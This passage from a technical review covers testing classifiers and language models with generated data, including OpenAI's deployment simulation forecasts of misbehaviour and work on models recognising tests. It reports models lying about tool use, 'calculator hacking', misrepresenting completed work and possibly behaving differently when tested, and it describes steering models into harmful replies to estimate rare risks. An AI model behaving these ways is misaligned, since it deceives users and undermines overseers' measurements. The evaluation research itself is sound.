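The classifiers under test can also provide a lower bound on TV, because their error rates on real and generated data cannot differ by more than TV. Kua and Song used this to compare four generators: a variational autoencoder, two kinds of diffusion model (DDPM and VP-SDE) and flow matching, which learns a velocity that carries noise to data. For each generator, they tested 36 image classifiers on the real test set and on about 5,000 generated images. The classifiers had four different designs and had trained on real images alone or on mixtures with generated ones. The largest gaps between the two error rates were:

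| Dataset | Variational autoencoder | DDPM | VP-SDE | Flow matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.77 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.70 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| DermaMNIST (skin lesions) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| BloodMNIST (blood cells) | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

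These numbers are easier to interpret than a discriminator's accuracy because they are errors a tester could have made. On the variational autoencoder's CIFAR-10 images, at least one classifier's error rate was off by 77 percentage points. The smallest values are weak evidence of any difference, since the largest of 36 noisy gaps will tend to be above zero by chance.

A low estimate of TV doesn't guarantee a close match either. In the skin-lesion data, one class makes up 67% of the real images but only 14% of the generated ones, because Kua and Song generated equal numbers of all seven classes. This difference alone makes TV at least 0.53, which a discriminator could have shown by calling an item real whenever its label was the common class. Yet the 36 classifiers gave estimates no higher than 0.40 for any generator.

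Generators also tended to get worse when trained on less real data. When DDPM was trained on only a fifth of the MNIST training images, the largest gap rose from 0.13 to 0.72. On CIFAR-100, the gap for VP-SDE rose from 0.08 to 0.31. Shorter training may explain part of this, because Kua and Song reduced the number of training steps in line with the data. Still, the result is a concern for testers who want a generator because they have few real examples.

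### Locating a generator's defects

A single number doesn't tell the tester what to fix. Particle physicists use the discriminator's output on individual items to find out. If C(x) is the probability that the discriminator gives to x being real, its estimate of the density ratio between real and generated data is

w(x) = C(x)/[1 − C(x)].

*How to Understand Limitations of Generative Networks* (Das, Favaro et al., 2023) looked for patterns among the items with very large or very small weights.

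They first tried this on a defect they had made themselves. From a set of simulated jets, which are sprays of particles from a collision, they removed all those above a certain mass to imitate a generator that omits rare cases. They then trained discriminators on 100,000 jets from the altered set and 100,000 from the original. The combined discriminators had an AUC of 0.495, no better than guessing. But the large weights all belonged to the heavy jets missing from the altered set. The AUC did not reveal the defect because it averages over all jets, and very few were affected.

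Das and colleagues then examined a real generator of particle showers, the cascades that a particle sets off in a detector. For photon showers, the AUC was 0.543, which might have seemed good enough. The weights revealed three separate faults:

- The generator produced too few faint showers that left no energy in the detector's last layer.
- It produced too many showers in which a single cell held all the energy in that layer, apparently to compensate for the first fault.
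- It produced too few showers that started late and left little energy in the first layer.

Das and colleagues attributed the first two faults to noise they had added during training, which could push a faint cell just above or below the detector's energy threshold. They suggested changing or removing the noise. In another generator, the weights pointed to errors in the mass of the third jet in a collision, a quantity physicists do not usually check.

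A tester of image classifiers can similarly look at the real images with the largest weights. If many of them contain an air bubble, the generator probably produces too few bubbles. The tester could then give generated images with bubbles more weight, but Das and colleagues warn that reweighting can cause problems where the weights are large.

The method is harder to apply outside physics. Das and colleagues trained some of their discriminators on 60,000 to 2.7 million simulated events, whereas with 200 tissue patches, a discriminator's largest weights could easily be due to chance. Physical quantities such as mass and energy also helped Das and colleagues interpret their results. *Generative Models and Statistical Validation* (Diefenbacher, Palacios Schweitzer and Kasieczka, 2026) describes fundamental physics as one of the few fields that have samples from a meaningful ground truth and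 also demand strict statistical standards.

### Fréchet distance, precision and recall

Developers of image generators more often report quality scores such as the Fréchet Inception Distance. This score uses a pretrained network to turn each image into a list of features, then compares only the averages, variances and correlations of those features in the real and generated images. It would not distinguish a feature that is always either −1 or 1, in equal proportions, from one that follows a bell curve centered on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, because both have the same average and variance. The score also ignores labels, and a rare group of images has little effect on it.

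A generator with a better distance can therefore be worse for testing. On handwritten digits, Kua and Song measured a distance of 20.9 for the variational autoencoder and 5.0 for DDPM, where lower is better. But the largest gap between a classifier's error rates on real and generated data was 0.03 for the autoencoder and 0.13 for DDPM.

Precision and recall scores help distinguish unrealistic images from gaps in what the generator produces. Precision is the share of generated images that lie close to real ones in the feature space, and recall is the share of real images that lie close to generated ones. A generator that produces excellent cars but no cyclists would have high precision and reduced recall. The scores are a poor measure of proportions, since a real image of a cyclist can count as covered even if the generator produces cyclists a tenth as often as it should. They also depend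 on which features the tester uses and how close two images must be to count as neighbours.

### Correcting an automatic grader

If the model labels real inputs instead of generating new ones, real labels can correct the estimated error rate as well as expose faults. Suppose a tester uses the model to grade a classifier's outputs on 10,000 unlabelled real inputs, and the estimated error rate is 8%. People then label a random sample of 200 inputs of the same kind and find that the classifier is wrong on 12% of them. The model's grades for those 200 gave an error rate of 9%, which is three percentage points too low. Adding that difference to the first estimate gives 8 + (12 − 9) = 11%.

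Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. In general,

corrected error = grader's error rate on the unlabelled inputs + average of (true mark − grader's mark) on the labelled inputs,

where a mark is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer. The grader can be biased, because the second term measures its bias and removes it on average. The labelled inputs do have to be a random sample from the same distribution as the unlabelled ones, and the tester must not have used them to train or adjust the grader.

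The corrected estimate has a smaller sampling error. The 200 labels alone would give an estimate of 12%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4.5 percentage points either way. If the grader flags 17 of the 24 errors among the 200 and raises one false alarm, the corrected estimate has an interval of about 2.8 points either way, which would require about 500 labels without the grader.

A poor grader can widen the interval around the corrected estimate. If it caught only six of the 24 errors and raised 12 false alarms, it would still report 9%, but the interval would grow to about 5.4 points either way. The tester could reduce this widening by giving the grader's marks less weight.

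The method works because the grader and the people judge the same inputs. In the example, the grader found a higher error rate among the 200 labelled inputs than among the 10,000, which suggests that the 200 happened to be slightly harder than average. The correction therefore lowers the estimate from 12% to 11%.

Generated inputs provide no such comparison. Suppose the classifier is wrong on 8% of 10,000 generated examples and 12% of the 200 real ones. The tester could try to correct the generated figure by adding the difference between the two, but

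8 + (12 − 8) = 12%,

which is just the result from the 200 real examples. The generated figure cancels out whatever its value. No generated example corresponds to a particular real one, so the generated set can't reveal whether the 200 real examples were unusually hard.

A tester could still average the two figures to get 10%. The average would vary less from sample to sample, but would keep half of the generator's bias, whose size is unknown. The tester could also train a grader on the generated examples and then apply it to real inputs. The generator's faults would make the grader less accurate, but the real labels can correct for them.

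### OSYN

Hoang Thanh and colleagues turned the lower bound described earlier into a method called OSYN, which needs a few hundred real labels. With one region around each real example, the bound for a finite number of examples is

true error rate ≥ (√(G − E − B + D) − √D)².

Here G is the classifier's error rate on a selected set of generated points, and E is the average difference between its losses on generated and real examples in the same region. B allows for the small number of real labels, and D for the limited number of generated points. With many generated points, D is close to zero and the bound is approximately G − E − B.

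The bound holds for any selected set with suitable numbers of points in each region, so OSYN searches for the set that makes it as high as possible:

1. It generates a large batch, counts the points in each region and uses the proportions as estimates of the regions' real probabilities. It then decides how many points to select from each region, keeping the numbers within a chosen distance of equal.
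2. It generates more points over several rounds and discards those too far from the real example in their region.
3. In each region, it keeps the points with the highest value of the loss on the generated point minus the difference between that loss and the loss on the real example.

The third step has a surprising consequence when the loss is either 0 or 1. If the classifier is right on the real example, every generated point in that region has a value of 0. If the classifier is wrong on the real example, a generated point has a value of 1 when the classifier is wrong on it too, and −1 otherwise. OSYN therefore keeps the misclassified points if it can find enough of them. G − E then equals the share of selected points that lie in regions where the real example was misclassified.

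This share is just the error rate on the real labels, with each label weighted by the size of its region. The generated points help set those weights but provide no further evidence about how often the classifier is wrong. B also reflects this. With 500 equal regions and an 80% confidence level for this part of the bound, B is four percentage points, the same allowance that Hoeffding's inequality, a standard formula, gives for an error rate measured on 500 labelled examples.

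Hoang Thanh and colleagues first tested OSYN on simulated points from five overlapping clusters. For eight classifiers with true error rates of 4.3–7.1%, OSYN's bounds were 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points too low. The error rate on generated points without any selection was more accurate, within 0.2 points of the true rate for every classifier. In another simulation, they gradually moved the generator's clusters away from the real ones. The bound for a decision tree fell from 5.6% to 3.5%, while its true error rate was about 7%.

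They then used three tables of real data: credit-card defaults, responses to a bank's marketing campaign, and incomes. The small test set had 500 records, of which 200 came from the rarer class. That class makes up only 12–24% of the full tables, so the classifiers' error rates on the small set were often far too high. The results for eight classifiers on each table were:

| Dataset | True error rates | OSYN bound, points below the truth | Unselected generated data, points from the truth |
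|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | 17.4–27.2% | 0.3–4.5 | 2.3–8.3 too high |
| Bank | 9.4–11.7% | 0.2–2.6 | 7.9–14.9 too high |
| Income | 13.4–22.0% | 0.6–2.6 | from 2.7 too low to 1.3 too high |

OSYN's bounds never exceeded the true error rate, and most were quite close to it. But the generator had learned from the same large set of labelled records that defined the true error rate (about 31,600 for the bank data), and a tester with that many labels wouldn't need OSYN.

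In another experiment on the bank data, Hoang Thanh and colleagues trained the generator on only the 500 test records. For a neural network with a true error rate of 10.5%, the error rate on unselected generated data rose to 46.5%, while OSYN's bound was still 8.3%. They present this as evidence that the method works even with a poor generator. It probably works largely because the selection removes most of the influence of the generated labels. Their advice on settings is also less helpful than it seems, since they identified good settings by comparing each bound with the true error rate.

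The experiments compared OSYN with the bootstrap, a standard resampling method, without correcting the bootstrap for the skewed test set. A simple correction might have done well. Suppose a classifier is wrong about 60% of the bank customers who accept an offer and 4% of those who don't. On a test set with 40% acceptances, its error rate would be 26.4%. Weighting the two groups by their real shares, 11.7% and 88.3%, gives 10.6%. With labels for 200 customers who accepted and 300 who didn't, a lower limit at 80% confidence would be about 9.6%. OSYN's bound for the neural network in the main experiment was 7.8%. OSYN also took about three hours on the income data, while the bootstrap took five seconds.

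The method's main weakness is that it relies on Q to estimate the regions' real probabilities. Suppose the classifier is wrong on 40 of the 500 real examples, and their regions contain 8% of real data. If the classifier is wrong throughout those regions and right elsewhere, its true error rate is 8%. A generator that puts 15% of its points in those regions would give a bound of about 15 − 4 = 11%, which is higher than the true error rate. Generating more points would not help. If the regions can be determined from inputs alone, a tester with plenty of unlabelled real inputs could instead count how many fall in each region.

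### Real data from the wrong distribution

All these methods compare Q with the distribution the real data came from, which is normally S before release. Suppose a generator perfectly reproduces the distribution of tissue patches from the three source hospitals, including the 0.5% with air bubbles. The best discriminator will be right only half the time, and prediction-powered inference will converge to an error rate of 1.195%, even with perfect labels. But at the hospital that buys the classifier, where bubbles are twice as common, the true error rate will be 1.390%.

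A generator can even score worse on these checks because it is closer to deployment. If a developer expects more bubbles at the new hospital and doubles their share in the generated patches, Q will match P in this example. A good enough discriminator will then distinguish Q from S, and correcting the generator to match the real patches would make the test worse. To find out whether the change was right, the developer needs patches from the new hospital. Unlabelled patches are enough to estimate how common bubbles are there, but measuring how often the classifier gets patches with bubbles wrong requires labels.

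## Forecasting a language model's failures by simulating its deployment

Most prompts to a language model have no single correct answer, so its developer can't check the replies against labels. The developer instead uses a grader, usually another language model, to mark each reply 1 if it contains a certain kind of failure, such as a false claim to have searched the web, and 0 otherwise. Predicting before release how often replies will be marked 1 in use is then the same problem as predicting a classifier's error rate.

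Let a context h be a conversation up to and including the user's latest message, and let g(h, y) be the grader's mark for the reply y. The failure rate is

R_P = average of g(h, y), for h from P and y from the model,

where P is now the distribution of contexts that users will create after the release. Nobody has a sample of these in advance. But a company that already runs an older model has a huge number of contexts from that model's users, and it can give them to the new one.

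### Replaying recorded conversations

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how they did this at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Their method, deployment simulation, has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
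2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has tracked before, and add any to the list.
4. Fix a grader for each kind of misbehaviour and count how often it marks a reply as a failure. This share is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare.

This test takes real conversations between users and the old model and replaces only the last reply with one from the model under test, so no generative model simulates the users. The contexts are drawn from a source distribution S, the old model's traffic. The forecast can be wrong because S differs from the deployment distribution P or because the test doesn't reproduce the deployed system exactly.

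A deployed model's replies also affect what its users type next, and simulating only one reply misses this effect. Williams and colleagues simulated several turns in preliminary experiments but saw no meaningful improvement.

The researchers studied four releases in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with identifying details removed. They left out business accounts, conversations with attached files and traffic from OpenAI's coding agent, so the main results apply only to part of what people do with the models. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involve harmful content, such as harassment, and most of the others involve dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a tool.

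The grader, GPT-5 Thinking, has to be extremely accurate because these failures are rare. Even the most common kind appeared in only about 0.3% of GPT-5.4's replies. A grader that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000 would add about 10 false failures per 100,000 replies, more than GPT-5 Thinking found in several categories. The grader would also make the same mistakes before and after release, so a forecast could match the outcome even if both were wrong. Williams and colleagues used graders that OpenAI had validated for earlier safety reports, but the comparison after release only tests how well they forecast the grader's marks.

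### Forecasts and outcomes

The strictest test was on GPT-5.4. The team publicly registered its forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The team couldn't have fitted the new forecasts to the outcomes, but OpenAI didn't have the new forecasts when it decided to release the model. The forecasts for earlier models were all retrospective.

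Across three releases and 20 categories, the logarithms of the forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the real rate were 10 per 100,000, a forecast with that error would be either 15 or 6.7 per 100,000.

The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some kinds of failure are about a hundred times as common as others in every model. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the forecasts and about 0.87 for simply assuming that every rate stays the same as for the previous model, GPT-5.2.

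The team had registered a test of whether the simulation would beat this assumption, and it didn't. The test scored each forecast by how probable it made the number of failures that the graders later found. The simulation did better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). These are some of the rates per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
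|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

The simulation predicted the tripling of lies about tools almost exactly, but it also predicted that fabricated facts would halve, and they became more common. Its largest error was underestimating calculator hacking by a factor of 21. In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search.

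Williams and colleagues put more weight on the 11 categories in which the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation beat the old rates in eight of these, but in only three of the other nine. Developers most need to know about large changes, but this comparison favours the simulation because it includes only categories in which the old rate was a poor guide. Before release, a developer can see only where the forecast differs from the old rate. The forecast differed by more than a factor of two in five categories, and it was closer than the old rate to the eventual rate in two of them.

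The simulation predicted changes in failure rates better than OpenAI's existing evaluations, which use real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. The comparison covered nine kinds of harmful content across the three releases, or 27 cases. In 13 of these, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of the 13, and the existing evaluations in seven. Three of the evaluations' six misses concerned extremism, where their prompts produced no failures in any model and so predicted no change. Without those three cases, the scores would be nine and seven out of ten. Over all 27 cases, the simulation was right 20 times and the existing evaluations 16 times.

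Results on hard prompts also have to be converted into a failure rate. For each category, the team fitted a line relating three earlier models' results on the prompts to their real failure rates. The simulation's forecasts for GPT-5.4 were better than the resulting estimates in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). This is only tentative evidence, because the team corrected a mistake in the estimates after seeing the outcomes. Before the correction, the simulation's forecasts had been better in eight categories.

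The search for new kinds of misbehaviour has had one success. Williams and colleagues found that an automated search of simulated replies would have revealed calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared. They already knew about the behaviour when they checked, and it was fairly common, so this is limited evidence that the search would find other kinds of misbehaviour. Failures too rare to appear in the replayed sample need different methods.

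### Test environment and user contexts

A forecast can miss because the test environment differs from the real one or because users bring different contexts to the new model. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations to GPT-5.4 after its release. Let r(new → old) be the simulated rate when the new model replies to the old model's contexts, r(new → new) the simulated rate when it replies to its own, and r(new) its real rate. Then

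r(new) / r(new → old) = [r(new) / r(new → new)] × [r(new → new) / r(new → old)].

The ratio r(new) / r(new → new) measures the fidelity of the test environment, because both rates use the same model and the same source of contexts. The ratio r(new → new) / r(new → old) measures the effect of the change in contexts, because both rates use the same model and test environment. If these ratios were 4 and 0.5, the two errors would partly cancel, and the forecast would be too low by a factor of only 2.

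The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they didn't generate replies with the software that serves ChatGPT's users. They have since fixed this, but the published forecasts don't show how much the fix helps.

A developer can look for this kind of error before release by replaying the old model's contexts to the old model itself. For harassment, the simulated rate for GPT-5.2 was 37.6 per 100,000, but the real rate was 56.0. The simulated rate for GPT-5.4 was almost the same, at 36.5, which suggested that the real rate would stay near 56 rather than fall sharply, as the simulated rate taken literally would imply. The real rate turned out to be 63.4.

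One possible correction is to multiply the old model's real rate by the simulated change, which gives 54 for harassment. This would have brought the forecasts for GPT-5.4 closer to the real rates for four of the nine kinds of harmful content in the comparison with hard prompts, but not for the other five. The simulation's bias evidently differs between models.

The choice of contexts still matters. For a typical category, the failure rate varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models, although OpenAI's changes to the models' standing instructions may explain part of this. Williams and colleagues sampled conversations from a long period and now think the most recent ones would have been better.

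Williams and colleagues found that contexts mattered less than the environment, but they studied successive versions of one chatbot, released a few months apart. They warn against assuming that the method would work for a model with a major new ability, which could attract users with quite different tasks.

### Simulated tools for coding agents

Replaying is harder for an agent, a model that carries out tasks by running commands, editing files and using online services. The result of each step depends on outside systems whose earlier state often can't be restored, and an unreleased model acting on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to forecast. Williams and colleagues therefore had a language model, GPT-5.4, write the responses the tools would have given.

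They used about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees working with a coding agent based on GPT-5.4, and had the newer GPT-5.5 redo the last part of each. The tool simulator could draw on four kinds of information:

- the original record, so that a repeated command could get the same result
- a copy of the code from the time of the conversation, on which it could run commands
- a database of past commands and the tools' responses
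- read-only access to online services

To measure realism, the team showed another copy of GPT-5.4 a real ending and a simulated one in random order and asked which was real. Without the extra information, it chose the simulated ending in 11.6% of pairs. With all of it, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected if it could not tell them apart.

A discriminator scoring close to chance doesn't prove that real and simulated endings are alike. The result also depends partly on how well the team tuned the instructions for the simulator and the judge, which it did over eight rounds. Comparing failure rates is a more direct check. When GPT-5.4 redid its own work with simulated tools, OpenAI found that the failure rates agreed with the real ones, though only just within the margin of error.

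The original record is most useful when the new model behaves much like the old one. If the new model does something its predecessor never did, the simulator has less relevant data, and a new kind of failure may appear in those cases.

### Public conversations as a substitute

OpenAI made all these measurements itself, on its own products and with its own graders. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports the results without testing them. It also says the simulation predicted error trends correctly 92% of the time, but that figure applies only to the 13 large changes. No outside group appears to have repeated the study, and nobody could repeat it exactly without OpenAI's private conversations.

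Outsiders can use public conversations instead. WildChat contains about a million from 2023 and 2024, whose users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting researchers publish their chats. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these to three GPT-5 models. The resulting forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts were right 63.9% of the time about which of two models would have the lower rate of a given failure.

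Forecasts based on conversations that are two or three years old are surprisingly good overall, but individual forecasts can be far off. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (2026), Sheahan and Carroll extended the test to five models and found a correlation of 0.65 between forecast and real rates on a logarithmic scale. 95% of the real rates were within a factor of about 11 of the forecast. For a forecast of 10 failures per 100,000, that is a range of about 1 to 110.

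WildChat did worst on six categories involving tools and longer tasks, such as lying about tools and misrepresenting completed work. Its errors there were about 37 times as large as in the other categories. This is unsurprising, since about two-thirds of its conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were a single greeting. WildChat still revealed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, at about the rate seen in real use.

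Outside testers also usually can't see a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it replies, which can reveal whether a false statement was deliberate. In the original study, hiding this reasoning from the grader raised the average error factor from 2.5 to 3.1 for the categories that depend on it, though the difference could be due to chance. Sheahan and Carroll found that hiding it made the forecasts for concealed uncertainty about three times worse.

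They also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 judging whether each reply was misaligned in any way. Eleven of the models had scores from Petri, a tool from the AI company Anthropic that generates whole conversations designed to provoke serious misbehaviour. The two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order.

The striking agreement between real and generated conversations concerns only the ranking. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both methods may mostly be detecting ordinary faults, such as invented facts, in which case the agreement would be weak evidence about rarer and more dangerous behaviour. Their judge, an OpenAI model, may have favoured other OpenAI models. Replacing it with an older model hardly changed the ranking, but that model also came from OpenAI.

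### Recognising replayed conversations as tests

A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it than it would in use. To see whether replaying avoids this problem, Williams and colleagues compared real conversations with GPT-5.2, replayed ones and a collection of standard tests, which included coding tasks, mathematics problems and scenarios designed to tempt a model into deception. They used three measures:

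| Measure | Real conversations | Replayed conversations | Standard tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A detector classifies the conversation as a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| The model's reasoning mentions a test of its alignment | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0–26.8% |
| The model's reasoning refers to how it is overseen | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76.0% |

The detector was a separate copy of GPT-5.2 that read the whole conversation. It is a discriminator like those used to check generated images, so its results give a lower bound on the total variation distance between the test conversations and real ones. The bound is 0.989 − 0.054, or about 0.93, for the standard tests and about 0.003 for replayed conversations.

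The detector relied largely on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". Replayed conversations contain real users' messages, so they have no more of these signs than real conversations do. Nobody tested whether the detector could directly tell replayed conversations from real ones, which would have been a harder check of the simulation.

GPT-5.2 was also replying in conversations that contained its own earlier replies. In a simulation run before a release, the new model's predecessor would have written those replies, and the new model might detect that they were not its own. The experiment didn't test this.

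### Users simulated by language models

A developer with no recorded conversations can generate the users too. In τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents, a language model plays a customer who wants to change a flight or return a purchase. It generates all the customer's messages from a task description fixed in advance. The agent under test tries to help, and a program then checks whether the agent has left the company's database in the right state.

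*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested the same agent on the same 165 tasks with 451 people and with 31 language models playing the customer. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable one. A tester who relied on that model would have expected the agent to fail 22% of the time, but it failed 36% of the time with people.

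The simulated customers were too easy to deal with. They tended to give all the necessary details at once, stay polite and cooperate when the agent made a mistake. 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's, and GPT-4o was polite about three times as often as people were. Four models trained to imitate users or human conversation erred in the other direction, with lower success rates than people. Zhou and colleagues think these models scored lower because they followed the task instructions poorly, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean a more realistic customer.

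The automatic check was another source of error. The human customers judged 70.6% of the conversations it counted as failures to be successful, and 33% of those it counted as successes to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Customers can't see the database and may sometimes be wrong, but even a perfect simulation of users would not remove this disagreement.

The size of the gap also depends on who the real users are. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 of the shopping tasks. They chose three tasks from each of six difficulty levels, based on how often the agent had succeeded in five attempts with a simulated customer (0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100%), so the simulated success rate averaged 50%. With American participants, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time, which looks close to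 the simulated rate.

The errors are much larger than those in the averages when tasks are grouped by the agent's success rate with the simulated customer. On tasks where the agent had always failed with the simulated customer, it succeeded with 30.8% of the Americans. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time, its success rate with the Americans was only 39.0%. Weighted by the number of attempts, the average difference between the simulated and actual success rates was 15.1 percentage points. It was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English, with whom the agent also succeeded less often.

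Some of this difference would probably appear even if the simulated customers were perfectly realistic. An agent that succeeds at a task 30% of the time will fail five times in a row about 17% of the time, which puts the task in the 0% level. But this kind of chance can't easily explain why the simulation was less accurate for one group than for another, since every group had the same pool of tasks.

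The agent's measured success rate also depends on which model plays the customer. Seshadri and colleagues tested the same agent with four different models as the customer and got average success rates between 67.0% and 75.9% on the full set of 115 shopping tasks. They also examined 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. The agent alone was to blame for 48.9% of the simulated failures but only 24.5% of the failures with people. People more often caused the failure themselves, for example by misunderstanding the task or completing only part of it. A developer who studied only the simulated failures would therefore see too few of the problems that confused or careless users cause.

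Better instructions for the simulated customer may help, but the evidence is mixed. Seshadri and colleagues reduced the gap for some of the worst-affected groups by telling the simulator to be less polite. Zhou and colleagues rewrote their instructions to reflect what they had learned about real customers. This made some of the simulator's habits more realistic, but its overall resemblance to people and its predictions of success got worse.

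A more reliable remedy is to have people do a random sample of the same tasks. The tester can then use the difference in success rate between people and simulated customers on that sample to correct the simulated success rate for all the tasks, as real labels can correct an automatic grader. This can't correct for tasks that differ from what real customers want.

### A safety classifier on generated and live prompts

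Developers also use generated prompts to test classifiers that flag misuse of language models. Anthropic built one with the US National Nuclear Security Administration to detect conversations about developing nuclear weapons. The agency couldn't share classified information and the company had to protect its users' privacy, so they tested the classifier on hundreds of generated prompts. It detected 94.8% of the concerning prompts and raised no false alarms, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%.

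These percentages imply that about 73% of the prompts were concerning and 27% were harmless. If there were 400 prompts, about 108 were harmless. With no false alarms among those 108, the actual false-alarm rate on such prompts could still be as high as 2.7%, at 95% confidence.

On live conversations, the classifier did raise false alarms, flagging some users who were only discussing the news when events in the Middle East drew attention to nuclear weapons. Anthropic says the classifier still performed well overall and caught test prompts from staff who didn't know it was running. It also says a second system, which reviews flagged conversations together, correctly classified the news discussions as harmless. But Anthropic doesn't give a false-alarm rate for live conversations, so outsiders can't calculate how far the generated test's result was from the real rate.

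Even a small difference would matter because real attempts at misuse are rare. If one conversation in 100,000 were concerning and the classifier wrongly flagged 0.1% of the others, it would raise about 100 false alarms for every real case.

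## Rare failures, and proofs over generated inputs

Some failures are so harmful that a developer wants evidence that they almost never happen. Even a very rare failure can happen often in a widely used system. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of more than 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT. At that rate, a failure that affects one reply in a million would occur about 2,500 times a day. Generated data seem well suited to measuring such rates, because a generator can produce millions of test inputs.

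### Tests without a single failure

Suppose a tester draws n independent inputs from Q and the classifier gets all of them right. If its generated-data error rate were r, the probability of this result would be (1 − r)^n. The 95% upper limit on the error rate is the value of r that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − r)^n = 0.05, so r ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To claim an error rate below one in a million, the tester needs about three million draws without a failure, or about 4.7 million if there is one failure. A tester who changes the classifier to fix that failure has to start again with new draws.

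The rule assumes that the tester notices every failure. If a grader catches only half of them, three million draws with no detected failures give an upper limit of two in a million on the failure rate.

The limit also applies only to R_Q(f). The true error rate can exceed R_Q(f) by as much as TV(P, Q), so to claim a deployment error rate below one in a million, the tester needs a TV well below one in a million and extra draws to leave room for it. With a TV of 0.1%, which would be remarkably good, three million draws without an error would show only that the true error rate is below about 0.1001%, roughly a thousand times the rate the tester wanted to rule out. The tester can't establish a smaller TV from samples alone.

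### Importance sampling

In direct sampling, most draws are inputs that the classifier handles easily. If a failure has a probability of one in 100,000, a million draws produce only about ten examples, and the standard error of the estimate is about a third of its value. Importance sampling instead draws from a distribution in which failures are common. The tester then weights each failure by the density ratio, as in the earlier correction for air bubbles.

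Suppose a classifier makes mistakes only on tissue patches that have both an air bubble and a fold. These make up one in 100,000 patches in deployment, and the classifier gets 10% of them wrong, so its true error rate is one in a million. The tester sets a generator to put both defects in half of its patches. Each of these patches gets a weight of 0.00001/0.5 = 0.00002. In a test of 1,000 patches, about 500 have both defects and the classifier gets about 50 of those wrong. The estimate is

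50 × 0.00002 / 1,000 = 0.000001,

which is correct. Its standard error is about 14%. For the same precision, direct sampling would need about 53 million patches.

As with the bubbles, the weight depends on what the tester believes about deployment. If the two defects actually occur together in one deployment patch in 10,000, the estimate is ten times too low, and the tester cannot detect the error from the 1,000 patches.

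Many generators can't supply the weights. A GAN, for example, produces images without calculating how probable they are. A tester can still draw the GAN's random codes from a different distribution and weight them exactly, because the original distribution of the codes is known. But the result is an estimate of R_Q(f). Small errors in a density can also multiply. If a model of users' text overstates the probability of each word by 1%, the weight for a 500-word text will be wrong by a factor of about 145.

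### Rare replies from language models

Importance sampling is easier when the randomness comes from the language model under test. The tester can calculate the exact probability of a reply to a given prompt by multiplying the probabilities that the model assigns to the reply's tokens (words or parts of words).

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used this to estimate how often a model gives a harmful reply to a given request. They first showed that a single reply is a poor test, by putting 313 harmful requests to five openly available models with safety training. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most probable token, but to 74% of them at least once when they sampled 10,000 replies per request. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

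Angell and colleagues used activation steering to make harmful replies common. They calculated the average difference between the model's internal activations on safe and unsafe examples, then added a multiple of it as the model wrote. Stronger steering makes harmful replies more common, but it also makes replies less like those the original model would write, so a few very large weights can dominate the estimate. They reduced this problem by blending the steered model's probabilities with the original's, and by switching to the original model partway through a reply. Blending also ensures that any reply the original model could write remains possible, which the weighting requires.

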